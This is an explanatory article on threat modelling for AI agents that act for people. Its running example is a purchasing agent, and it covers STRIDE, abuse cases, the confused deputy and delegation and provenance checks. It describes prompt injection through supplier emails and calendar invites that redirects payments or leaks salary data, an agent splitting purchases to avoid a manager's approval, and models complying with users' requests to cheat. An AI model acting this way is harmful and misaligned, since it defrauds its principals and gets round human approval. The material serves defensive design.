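# Threat modelling for systems in which AI acts on people's behalf: the abuse cases to cover and the ones often missed

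## What is a threat model, and what changes when an AI acts for a person?

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, who could harm it, how they could do so, and what safeguards are in place. Software engineers have written threat models for decades, preferably before building the system, because flaws are easier to fix in a design than in a running product. Threat models now also have to cover systems in which AI agents act for people. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as write, such as placing an order, sending a message or changing a file. The person it acts for has delegated to it, which means she has given it part of her authority, the set of actions she is allowed to take.

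### Four questions

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises threat modelling around four questions. A team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it is going to do about it, and whether it has done a good job. Shostack, who developed the wording between 2006 and 2014, prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to reopen everything it has already built. People can answer "What can go wrong?" without first agreeing on what a threat is. "What are we going to do about it?" leaves room to mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. For example, a company that photographs customers' identity documents at sign-up and never looks at the pictures again may do best to eliminate the risk by no longer taking them.

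The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by some of Shostack's colleagues, changed the last question to whether the job was good *enough*. Shostack agrees that this helps beginners, but he thinks it hurts in the long term because it's hard to tell what "enough" is.

He also advises each team to model the part it is working on. He knows that some threats show up only when someone looks at the whole system, but he thinks looking for them leaves a team with fewer findings it can act on. That seems a fair trade for an ordinary mobile app. It is a worse one where AI agents hold delegated authority, because much of the danger there comes from interactions between parts that different teams or companies own.

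Suppose a company buys its supplies through an AI agent. A clerk asks for what the office needs, and the purchasing agent may place orders of up to 5,000 euros for her. A manager approves larger orders. An administrator writes the policy that contains these limits. The purchasing agent uses a sub-agent, a second AI program with a narrower job, to read the suppliers' email and report prices and delivery dates. A payment service executes the orders. This description roughly answers the question "What are we working on?" In a full modelling procedure, the team would refine it into a diagram before considering what can go wrong.

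### Assets, adversaries, boundaries and STRIDE

A pharmacy illustrates the basic terms. An asset is anything whose loss or damage would hurt someone with a stake in the system, such as the stock of controlled medicines. An adversary is a party who could do that harm, such as someone who wants the medicines but has no prescription. A trust boundary is a line in a system diagram across which data or requests pass between parties with different authority. In the pharmacy, this is the counter. Customers make requests across it, but only staff can reach the shelves behind it.

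In 1999 Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, at Microsoft, sorted threats into six categories whose initials spell STRIDE. Analysts check each part of a diagram and each boundary crossing against these categories.

| Category | What happens | Property lost | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes for someone else | Authenticity | A stranger collects a prescription in a neighbour's name |
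| Tampering | Someone alters data without permission | Integrity | A patient changes 10 tablets to 100 on the paper |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an act and nobody can prove it | Non-repudiability | A customer denies having collected a parcel for which nobody took a signature |
| Information disclosure | Someone learns what they should not | Confidentiality | An assistant reads a diagnosis aloud in front of the queue |
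| Denial of service | Someone keeps others from using the system | Availability | A prankster ties up the telephone all morning |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers beyond their own | Authorisation | A Saturday assistant opens the medicines cabinet with the till key |

The list is a memory aid. How much such analyses miss has to be measured, but there is reason to expect gaps. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains that security is a negative requirement because the aim is to prevent *all* unauthorised use. To prove success, a designer would have to show that she had anticipated every possible threat. The paper adds that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, which it calls the biggest complication of all.

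### Abuse cases and misuse cases

A category such as "tampering" is too coarse to design against until someone specifies who does what to whom. Software designers already described wanted behaviour with use cases, each a complete interaction between a system and the parties outside it, such as a cash withdrawal at an ATM. In *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, McDermott and Fox (1999) adapted the use case for developers who were not security specialists. An abuse case is also a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors, but its results harm the system, one of the actors or a stakeholder.

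They count an interaction as an abuse case only if it causes *actual* harm. Revealing a session key, the secret that protects one exchange between computers, to the wrong party does not qualify, because nobody has yet used the key to read a message or alter a record. If the thief then posts the key on a public website, they do call it an abuse case. The line looks a little arbitrary, since nobody has used the posted key either. Still, the rule forces an analyst to name a victim and a loss.

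An abuse case also has to state how much privilege the abuser needs, starting from the minimum. Anyone who controls the whole machine can do anything, so a designer learns very little from a case that begins with total control. McDermott and Fox record each actor's resources, skills and long-term objectives. They add a separate actor where a legitimate user might turn hostile, so their model of a teaching laboratory would have a Malicious Student as well as a Student. They note that some customers are very sensitive about discussing whether legitimate users might turn hostile.

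Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, define a misuse case as the inverse of a use case, meaning a function the system should not allow, or a completed sequence of actions that ends in loss for the organisation or a particular stakeholder. Misuse cases overlap heavily with McDermott and Fox's abuse cases. The clearest difference is that McDermott and Fox draw abuse cases on separate diagrams, whereas Sindre and Opdahl put misuse and ordinary use on the same diagram, with arrows showing which ordinary functions prevent or detect a misuse and which ones the misuser exploits. The shared diagram makes it easy to see how often an attack consists of the system's normal functions, as when someone floods a web shop.

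They also differ on intent. McDermott and Fox write of harm that the abusing actor intends, while Sindre and Opdahl allow that some misuse is accidental. Allowing for accidents is useful with AI agents, which can exceed their authority with no attacker present. Later usage still varies. Van Deursen and Cannegieter reserve "abuse case" for an outsider's attack and "misuse case" for the acts of a legal user. The broadest sense is the most practical for systems with AI agents. In that sense, an abuse case is a described interaction that ends in harm to someone with a stake in the system, whoever caused it and whether or not anyone meant it.

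### Delegation and the rules that limit it

In computer security, a principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority a system recognises. Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal the unit of accountability. When a principal who has access authorises another, they call it "propagation", though the more common word now is delegation. Each delegation in a chain may narrow authority but never widen it, a rule called attenuation. If the clerk's limit is 5,000 euros, she cannot authorise the agent to spend 8,000, and the agent cannot give the sub-agent a right it lacks.

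*Least privilege* is one of eight design principles proposed by Saltzer and Schroeder and reprinted in *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017). It requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. The sub-agent in the purchasing example needs to read a mailbox but doesn't need to place orders, so it should have no means of placing them.

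*Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object against the requester's authority, including during recovery and maintenance. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify where each request came from. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

*Separation of privilege* means that a lock needs two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Banks use this for safe-deposit boxes. Requiring the manager's approval for orders above 5,000 euros applies the same principle.

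### The confused deputy

Even with all of this in place, a program can still do the wrong thing with authority it legitimately holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. One of its compilers, a program that translates source code for the machine, kept usage statistics in its own directory and had permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

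Hardy has trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote the output was correct at first, but became wrong when the company later gave the compiler the extra permission. A list of forbidden file names would have needed updating for every new sensitive file. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the company that installed it, with no way to indicate which one a given request relied on. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that mistakenly uses it for someone who lacks that authority.

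Tymshare first tried to fix the problem by adding a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and proves the holder's right to use it. The user gives the compiler a ticket for her output file, and a user who has no ticket for the billing file cannot give the compiler one. Hardy had a stake in this remedy because he was senior architect at a company whose operating system was built on capabilities, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on the remedy.

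### When a language model chooses the action

Hardy's compiler followed fixed code, whereas an AI agent works out what to do next, and this separates roles that used to coincide. With an ordinary purchasing form, the clerk decides what to buy, picks the supplier and submits the order under her own login. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that with agents four parties may all differ: the user who requests a task, the actor that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials (passwords or digital tokens that a service accepts as proof of identity or authority), and the service that receives the request. When the clerk uses a purchasing agent, she makes the request, the agent chooses the action, the company's software holds the payment credential, and the payment service receives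 a valid token with an amount and an account number.

The review arranges the principals in five layers. Human users, here the clerk and the manager, are at the top. The layers below them are, in order, the operator (the company whose policy the administrator writes), the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools and services they act on. A mailbox belongs to the last layer. The sub-agent needs permission to read it, and strangers can leave text in it.

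That text can contain a prompt injection, meaning content that an AI system reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. A language model receives both the clerk's request and the supplier's email as text, and it cannot reliably tell that the first is an instruction and the second is only information. Suppose the email contains a line, written for any software that reads it, saying that payments now go to a different account. The sub-agent includes the line in its summary, the purchasing agent treats it as part of the task, and the payment service receives an order for 4,800 euros with the new account on it. The credential is genuine, the amount is under the limit, and nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server.

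Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content from the bottom layer uses the authority of the human at the top. The classification seems right, but prompt injection is worse in one respect. The user who caused the trouble in Hardy's example had an account on the machine, while a prompt injection attacker doesn't need one. In the purchasing case, an abuse case written as McDermott and Fox propose would list the ability to send an email as the minimal privilege and 4,800 euros in a stranger's account as the harm.

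An authorisation check, which decides whether the agent may do this particular thing for this particular clerk, could have stopped the payment. Authentication would not have, because it establishes only who is making a request, and this request really did come from the purchasing agent. Surapani and colleagues want a system to check authorisation afresh at every tool invocation, meaning every request through which the model makes something outside itself read, write or act. This is complete mediation applied to agents. An enforcement point, which is a component outside the AI model, allows or refuses each action under the policy.

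A check that compared only the credential and the amount would have approved the diverted payment, however often it ran. The review therefore has the enforcement point check two records: who delegated what to whom, and where the content behind the proposed action came from. The payment fails on the second record because the account number came from an email, not from the clerk or the administrator. Hardy's tickets would also help if the agent held one valid only for the supplier's known account, but they would not stop a hostile email from causing the agent to place an unnecessary order with that supplier.

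Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that none of the individual principles is new. They claim the novelty is in combining several principals, a planner whose choices are probabilistic, and untrusted text among its inputs. They found few documented deployments in which every consequential action can be traced to a person, stays within what that person delegated, and can be challenged afterwards. One of the main gaps they list is the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions. If the purchasing agent placed ten orders of 4,900 euros, each would be within its limit, and the company would spend 49,000 euros without the manager seeing any of the orders.

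## How is the threat model built, step by step?

In *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, build a threat model from the first drawing to the list of safeguards. They model human supervision of AI systems as if it were an ordinary computer application so that they can apply ordinary security methods. They establish what the system consists of, find the threats, choose countermeasures, and check that nothing important is missing. These four steps closely follow Shostack's four questions and also suit the purchasing system, with some additions for AI agents.

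### Drawing the data flows

The first step begins with a data flow diagram, which shows the parties and programs in a system, with arrows for the data that passes between them. Ditz and colleagues use a rectangle for an outside party, a circle for a process, and a double circle for several processes that a team will later break down in a more detailed diagram. A dashed line marks a trust boundary, which they call a privilege boundary.

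Their diagram has six nodes. Users, management and an external advisory board are rectangles. The AI system and the software that helps people supervise it are double circles. The overseers, whose job is to monitor the AI system and stop it if necessary, are a single circle because they do active work in the system.

Users send inputs to the AI system, receive its outputs, and can report problems directly to the overseers. The AI system sends the overseers data about how it is running, and the overseers send back interventions, such as a shutdown command. The overseers also pass the operating data to their software, which returns advice. They report to management, take instructions from it, and receive guidelines from the advisory board.

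The most useful decision in the drawing is to place the overseers inside the system, because the analyst then has to ask how someone could deceive or disable them. The route Ditz and colleagues draw for the operating data is more doubtful. They send it to the overseers first and then to the software, to emphasise the people, and note that this creates no new boundary crossing. But overseers usually know only what their screens display, so anyone who alters the software also alters what they know. A team modelling its own system should draw the path the data actually takes.

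In the purchasing system's diagram, the clerk, the manager, the administrator, the suppliers and the payment service are rectangles. The purchasing agent, the sub-agent and the enforcement point are circles. The purchasing team also needs the symbol for stored data, two parallel lines, which Ditz and colleagues did not need. The team uses it for the mailbox, the policy, a register of suppliers' bank accounts, the notes the agent keeps between tasks, and the log.

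The purchasing agent receives the clerk's request and the sub-agent's summary of the mailbox. It sends a proposed order to the enforcement point, which passes it to the payment service, or to the manager if it exceeds 5,000 euros. The administrator maintains the policy and the register. Another arrow runs from the suppliers to the mailbox, which is easy to forget because nobody in the company sends anything along it.

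### Privilege as the right to intervene

Ditz and colleagues find five privilege boundaries. One separates users from the AI system, and the other four separate overseers from users, the AI system, management and the advisory board. The diagram has five privilege levels: advisory, user, AI, oversight and superior. The advisory board writes guidelines but has no rights within the system. Users have the minimum rights they need, and the AI system has enough to do its work. Overseers rank above the AI system and below management.

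That order depends on an unusual definition of privilege. The term normally means the right to do things in a system, such as write data or run software. Ditz and colleagues extend it to the right to intervene, so that a party who can stop or correct another has the higher privilege. Suppose the manager in the purchasing example cannot read the mailbox or place an order himself, but can halt the purchasing agent. He ranks below the agent under the normal definition, but above it under the extended one.

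The extension also broadens "elevation of privilege" to include an AI system being able to override a command to stop, even if it has opened no new files. An analyst who considers only data access might miss this case.

A single ranking becomes awkward when one party has more power than another in some respects and less in others. For example, the purchasing administrator cannot approve an order for 8,000 euros, but he can raise the approval limit to 10,000, after which the order needs no approval. So it is safer to record, for each pair of parties, who can stop, overrule or reconfigure whom.

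### Entry points, exit points and assets

An entry point is where someone can get data or commands into the system, and an exit point is where data comes out. Ditz and colleagues list three entry points: the users' login, the overseers' login, and management's access to the oversight system. They record which privilege levels may use each one. Their three exit points are the AI system's output, the response to an overseer's login, and the reports to management.

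In the diagram, users' reports and the advisory board's guidelines both cross a privilege boundary on their way to the overseers, but the list has no entry point for either. Someone who forged a guideline or flooded the overseers with false reports would not need a login. This is a minor fault, because Ditz and colleagues present their lists as a starting point. An easy way to check any threat model for such gaps is to follow every arrow that crosses a dashed line and see whether it has an entry in the list.

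In the purchasing system, the entry points are the clerk's request window, the mailbox, the manager's approval screen, the administrator's editor for the policy and register, and the replies from the payment service. Only the mailbox is open to strangers. The exit points include the payments, the notes sent to suppliers with orders, and the summaries the clerk and manager read.

Ditz and colleagues sort assets into physical and abstract ones. Their physical assets are the overseers' credentials and any user data that the oversight system stores. The abstract ones begin with confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three standard aims of computer security. They then add four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research:

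- *Epistemic access*: the overseers understand the AI system well enough to judge it.
- *Causal power*: they can change what it does.
- *Self-control*: they govern their own actions.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want what the oversight is supposed to achieve.

These belong on the list of assets because an attacker can destroy them without stealing anything. The purchasing company would list its money, its credentials, the account register, the log and the confidential prices its suppliers quote. It should add the manager's ability to understand an order before he approves it.

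### Two graphs for every action

A data flow diagram shows where data travels but not whose authority an action relies on. Surapani and colleagues therefore draw the enforcement point's two records as separate graphs and warn that treating them as one obscures the analysis.

The delegation graph links the five layers of principals. In the purchasing system, an arrow from the clerk to the purchasing agent represents the right to place orders of up to 5,000 euros, and one from the agent to the sub-agent represents the right to read the mailbox. A well-formed graph obeys the attenuation rule. Delegations can branch and merge, so the graph need not be a single chain. The operator also sets its own limits. A clerk may ask for something company policy forbids, and a company may connect tools that a particular clerk has no right to use.

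The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. Its sources include the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, stored notes and tool output. In the purchasing case, text from a supplier moves from the mailbox to the sub-agent's summary and then into a proposed order.

The mailbox belongs to both graphs, because the sub-agent has authority to read it and strangers supply its text. Each action needs a check against both graphs, because an order can pass on one and fail on the other:

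| Proposed order | Delegation graph | Provenance graph | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper for 300 euros, requested by the clerk, to the registered account | Within the limit | Request from the clerk, account from the register | Allow |
| A copier for 6,000 euros, requested by the clerk, to the registered account | Over the limit | Request from the clerk, account from the register | Send to the manager |
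| Paper for 4,800 euros, requested by the clerk, to an account named in an email | Within the limit | Account from a stranger's text | Refuse |
| Gift cards for 7,000 euros, requested in an email | Over the limit | Request from a stranger's text | Refuse |

A system that checked only delegation would send the payment for the paper to the stranger's account, and one that checked only provenance would buy the copier without asking the manager.

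Surapani and colleagues trace a similar decision through a calendar assistant, in a worked example rather than an experiment. A user asks the assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The assistant first proposes to read the salary record. The enforcement point refuses because the user delegated only calendar reading and the proposal comes from untrusted text. The assistant then proposes the email, and the enforcement point refuses again because the user never delegated sending anything. The user can review the refusal and confirm it, approve the action once, or narrow its scope. Neither refusal depends on recognising the text as an attack, so the same two checks would also stop a harmless but mistaken instruction.

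For such a check, the system has to record more than a credential and an amount. Surapani and colleagues list the principals in the chain, the operation, its target, its details, the delegated scope, the time and state of the task, and the provenance. In their travel example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, and the sub-agent proposes to charge $847 under a $1,500 limit. The record ties the charge to that user, that destination and the search result showing the fare, so the same card and limit would not justify a flight to Osaka.

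Prices and delivery dates arrive by email, so the purchasing company cannot refuse every order that contains something from an email. Its policy has to specify which details may come from which sources. A price may come from the supplier, since the spending limit caps the damage, but an account number may not. This policy can be hard to enforce because when the sub-agent condenses ten emails into a paragraph, the link between each figure and its source can be lost. Surapani and colleagues list tracking sources through summaries as an open research problem. For account numbers, the company can avoid the problem by having the enforcement point fetch the number from the register and ignore whatever the agent supplies.

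### Lists that prompt the analyst

In the second step, the team checks each node and boundary in the diagram against STRIDE. Its six categories give little help to someone who has never seen an AI agent fail, so security groups have compiled longer lists of threats.

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposes a method called MAESTRO. It divides a system into seven layers:

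1. The foundation model.
2. The data operations.
3. The framework on which developers built the agent.
4. The infrastructure it runs on.
5. Evaluation and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across all the others.
7. The wider ecosystem of agents and users.

Huang lists threats for each layer and then asks how an attack could move between layers. In his example, an intruder breaks into the infrastructure and plants false data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the next version of the model. MAESTRO mainly adds to STRIDE a list of places to look for threats. The purchasing company's diagram shows its agent as one circle, but that circle contains a model, a framework and a monitoring tool, probably from three different firms.

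*Agentic AI* (2025), from OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, follows no particular method, partly because methods can put off newcomers. It starts from a reference architecture, a generic drawing of an agent with its tools and memory, and describes what can happen to each part. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, a playbook for applying Huang's method, reproduces the fifteen threats from OWASP's first edition, numbered T1 to T15. Some also appear in STRIDE, such as identity spoofing (T9) and repudiation (T8). Others are particular to agents: memory poisoning (T1), misuse of tools the agent is allowed to use (T2), false outputs that spread from one component to the next (T5), and human reviewers with more requests than they can examine (T10). The playbook adds threats numbered up to T47 and twelve "blindspot" threats of its own, and warns readers not to attribute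 these additions to OWASP.

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 for agentic applications, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, together with a minor update of the earlier document. The Top 10 covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, the supply chain, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. It adds a sense of priority and a link to actual events. *Agentic Security*, a presentation by one of the project's leaders (Sotiropoulos, 2026), illustrates goal hijacking with EchoLeak, a flaw through which a hidden instruction in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant disclose a user's data. Its illustration of the exploitation of human trust is similar to the purchasing example. An attacker gets false information into an assistant's memory, the assistant reports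 that it has verified a supplier payment, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment.

The Top 10 should not replace the list of fifteen threats. It has no headings for repudiation, resource overload or overwhelmed reviewers, which are separate entries in the longer list, so an analyst who worked only from the Top 10 could easily forget the log. The Top 10 does have a heading for the supply chain, which is not among the fifteen because OWASP had already covered it in its list for language-model applications.

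Applied to the purchasing system, STRIDE and the catalogues together produce findings such as these:

| STRIDE category | Finding | Catalogue entries |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger's program passes for the sub-agent and reports false prices | T9, ASI07 |
| Tampering | A false delivery rule from an email ends up in the agent's stored notes | T1, ASI06 |
| Repudiation | The log shows only the company's credential, so nobody can tell which clerk requested an order | T8 |
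| Information disclosure | The agent copies one supplier's confidential price into a note to a competitor | T2, ASI02 |
| Denial of service | A flood of emails occupies the sub-agent and urgent orders wait | T4 |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger's email uses the clerk's authority to make a payment | T6, ASI01 |
| No clear category | The agent splits a large purchase into ten orders, each below the limit | T2, ASI02 |
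| No clear category | The manager approves a bad order because the agent's explanation sounds certain | T15, ASI09 |

### Can STRIDE handle agents?

Huang thinks STRIDE is too narrow to cover threats unique to AI, such as poisoned training data, and poorly suited to autonomous behaviour and interactions between agents. He accepts it as a starting point that needs "significant augmentation". OWASP is less critical, but says analysts must expand STRIDE or map it to AI vulnerabilities.

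Much of Huang's list fits STRIDE's categories. Poisoning training data is tampering, and Ditz and colleagues classify it that way. Stealing a model is information disclosure, and impersonating an agent is spoofing. Denial of service appears by name in four of his seven layers. STRIDE can also treat the AI system as the adversary. Ditz and colleagues consider a model that pursues hidden aims and uses an overseer's credentials, and they classify this as spoofing.

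He is right about the last two rows of the table, though. Every STRIDE category describes someone violating a security property. When the agent splits a purchase into ten permitted orders, the requests are authentic, the data is intact and the agent is authorised to place each order. This could count as elevation of privilege, because the agent has avoided the manager's approval, but only if the policy limits the total as well as each order. The same problem arises without an adversary when an agent misreads "restock the meeting rooms" and buys forty chairs for 4,000 euros.

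Ditz and colleagues also had to widen the meaning of privilege and add four assets before they could use STRIDE to find threats to human oversight. STRIDE therefore works on agents if the diagram and asset list describe them properly, and if the team also asks what harm the system could do while every part of it stays within its permissions, which is not a question STRIDE contains. Neither Huang nor Ditz and colleagues tested how many more threats analysts find with the extra layers or definitions, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

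### Choosing countermeasures

For the third step, Ditz and colleagues propose a minimum set of six measures: intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency about the system's components, training for overseers, and red teaming, in which an independent group simulates attacks. Any serious system should have these, but most of them would do little to stop the redirected payment. Encryption would protect the hostile email in transit like any other email, and intrusion detection looks for signs of a break-in, which this attack did not involve.

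Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements specific to agents. A system should trace each action to a chain of principals, make each delegation explicit, and narrow authority at every step. It should also limit what permitted actions can do in combination, end authority when the task ends, check each action outside the model, and keep a log that the agents cannot alter. They cite a 2026 concept paper from a centre at NIST, the US standards institute, in support of the log requirement. That paper identifies audit-trail integrity as a gap and calls for records that agent systems cannot tamper with, but it is an early document and not yet a standard that companies can comply with.

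The requirement about combined actions is the hardest to meet. Two of the reviewers rated ten families of security mechanism against all seven requirements, and no family scored better than "partial" on this requirement. They are mainly concerned about information, because an agent that reads a calendar, a mailbox and a contact list can infer things that aren't in any one of them. Spending is easier to control, because the purchasing company can add up what the agent has spent for each clerk and supplier in a week and send the next order to the manager once the total passes 5,000 euros.

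Where the company puts its checks also matters. A check inside the software that runs the agent can use the provenance graph to refuse an order because the account number came from an email, but it can't stop a request that reaches the payment service by another route. A check at the payment service covers every route, but the service normally receives only a valid credential, an amount and an account number. Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single position offers both the context and the control, and they recommend several layers. The purchasing company needs at least two checks, one in the software that runs the agent and one at the payment service to refuse any account missing from the register.

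### Checking the result

Ditz and colleagues leave the fourth step mostly implicit in their discussion, but they advise estimating how easy each threat is to carry out and how much damage it would do, so that a team knows what to fix first. The redirected payment scores high on both because the attacker needs only an email and each success costs up to 5,000 euros.

Surapani and colleagues supply a more demanding check, a list of eight questions that a team must answer with evidence, such as a log excerpt or a test result. One is whether the system can trace every consequential action to a named person without anyone reconstructing the trail by hand. Another is whether cancelling a task also stops requests already under way. They expect most deployments to do badly on two others: whether any permission depends on the model's stated intentions being true, and whether any pair of permitted tools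 could together disclose more than the task requires. They base this expectation on their literature review, not on a survey of companies.

They also insist on counting false denials, which are legitimate actions that a safeguard blocks, because a system that refused everything would pass every attack test but be useless. The purchasing team therefore needs to pair each safeguard test with one that checks that a legitimate order goes through.

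### One complete abuse case

The team then writes up each serious finding as an abuse case that somebody can act on. The "Authority held" entry records the minimum authority the actor needs, as McDermott and Fox advised. The owner should be one person with enough power to make the repair. The redirected payment involves the mailbox, the agent, the register and the payment service, and without a single owner, the people who look after each could reasonably expect one of the others to deal with it.

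| Field | An outsider redirects a supplier payment by email |
|---|---|
| Actor | An outsider who wants money and knows that the company buys from this supplier |
| Authority held | None inside the company. The actor can send email to an address that the sub-agent reads |
| Precondition | The agent can take an account number from an email, and the checks cover only the credential and the amount |
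| Harm | The company pays up to 5,000 euros per order to a stranger and still owes the supplier |
| Rule broken | Payments may go only to accounts in the register, and only the administrator may change the register |
| Safeguard | The enforcement point takes the account number from the register, and the payment service refuses any account that is not in it. Before changing an entry, the administrator telephones the supplier on a number already on file |
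| Test | In a copy of the system with a dummy payment service, a tester sends an email announcing a new account and then requests an order. The payment must go to the registered account. The tester then submits an order naming the new account directly to the dummy service, which must refuse it. An ordinary order must go through |
| Owner | The head of purchasing, who controls both the register and the agent's configuration and repeats the test after any change to either |

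## How can people with legitimate access misuse the system?

Insider misuse is the harm people do with access that the organisation gave them. Most of the safeguards against an outsider who redirects a payment by email work by checking who made a request and whether that person had the authority to make it. They help much less when an authorised person makes an improper request, and they are useless if that person also controls the safeguard.

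It makes sense to separate insiders by what they control. In the purchasing system, the clerk is a user and controls only her own requests. The head of purchasing acts for the operator and chooses which tools and credentials the agent gets. The administrator writes the policy that the enforcement point applies. The managing director can dismiss any of them, and nobody in the system can refuse him.

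### The user who asks for something improper

Suppose the clerk wants a new laptop for her son. She asks the agent to order one for 1,200 euros from a registered supplier and have it sent to her home. The price is under her limit, she made the request herself, and the account number comes from the register, so the order passes both the delegation check and the provenance check without anyone having tricked the agent.

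The enforcement point still limits what the clerk can do because she can't change the policy. For example, it can refuse any delivery address that isn't the company's. But it can't check whether the office needs a laptop, so she could have one sent there and take it home. To catch that, a colleague has to confirm what arrived and where it went, and the log has to show which clerk requested the laptop.

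A human assistant asked to send an office laptop to a private house might ask why. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents resist improper requests as people do, and whether people ask for more dishonesty when a machine will carry it out.

### Do people cheat more when they delegate to AI?

The researchers ran 13 experiments across four main studies. In the first study, 597 people in the United States each saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent per point they reported, so someone who reported a six every time made 60 cents. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to leave the reporting to a machine, and each instructed it in a different way.

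| Method | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll herself | About 95% |
| Rules | Stated what the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

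A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were close to those in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues argue that this happens because cheating feels less wrong when people don't have to spell out the lie, as they do when they write the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6". Someone who turns a dial towards profit can cheat without specifying how the machine should misreport the roll, and can tell herself that she never asked for a lie. Even writing rules lowered honesty by about 20 percentage points, which the researchers had not expected.

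The 15% figure probably exaggerates the drop, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. A participant who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. This can't explain the whole drop, though, because the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers themselves.

The third study is closer to the clerk's situation, because participants gave their instructions in ordinary sentences. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a machine agent. These participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more of it from machines. The human and machine agents responded differently. Another 975 people acted as the human agents, and many of those told to cheat fully still reported the rolls honestly,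 although they would have earned more by complying. When the researchers gave 55 such instructions to four language models, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98%.

The fourth study used a tax instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their earnings, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. This time they did ask for slightly more dishonesty from machines, wanting machine agents to declare about 83% of the income on average and human agents 85%. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions. Machine agents carried out about 95% of them with dice and about 60% with the tax.

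The researchers also tried adding warnings, from a general reminder about fairness to an outright ban on misreporting die rolls. They put each warning either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's message. GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat at dice under every variant. The three newer models mostly refused only when the outright ban came at the end of the participant's message.

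All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a current agent would comply. The stakes were also tiny, and no participant risked losing a job. The finding about people is likely to last longer because it concerns how they give instructions, and a company can choose the format. A clerk who can type "sort me out a laptop" doesn't have to state an improper request outright, but would have to if the request window required the item, the reason and the delivery address. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine would do. They also want people to keep the option of not delegating, which 74% of participants in the last two studies said they would prefer in future.

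The company could add a ban on private purchases to every message the clerk sends, as the researchers did with die rolls, but it still should not count on the agent to refuse such purchases.

### The operator who gives the agent too much access

The head of purchasing wants the agent to know the company's plans before it negotiates with suppliers, so she connects it to everyone's email instead of just the purchasing mailbox. Later she asks it what the finance director has been writing about her department. The policy has rules about orders and suppliers but none about searching colleagues' email, so the enforcement point allows the search.

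The clerk has no right to read the finance director's email, but the connection lets her ask the agent what is in it. This makes the agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. The head of purchasing only wanted better prices, but the connection would be dangerous even if the clerk never abused it.

The head of purchasing controls how the agent is set up, so the safeguard has to be in the mail service. If the person who runs that service issues her a credential for one mailbox only, she can't extend it to others, because the attenuation rule prevents her from passing on access she never had. This protection disappears if the IT department gives her a master credential to avoid issuing separate ones.

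She is also responsible for the redirected-payment abuse case and repeats its test after every change, so if she is the adversary, she is testing for her own misuse. Someone outside purchasing should run the test and see the results first.

### The administrator who writes the policy

The administrator sets up a cleaning-supplies firm in his cousin's name, adds its account to the register, and writes a rule telling the agent to buy cleaning supplies there. The firm charges double the normal price. When the clerk asks for soap, the agent follows the rule, the enforcement point allows the purchase, and the payment service accepts the account because it is registered. The telephone call that should confirm a new account doesn't prevent the fraud because the administrator makes it himself. Each safeguard that stopped the stranger relies on a record or a step that the administrator controls.

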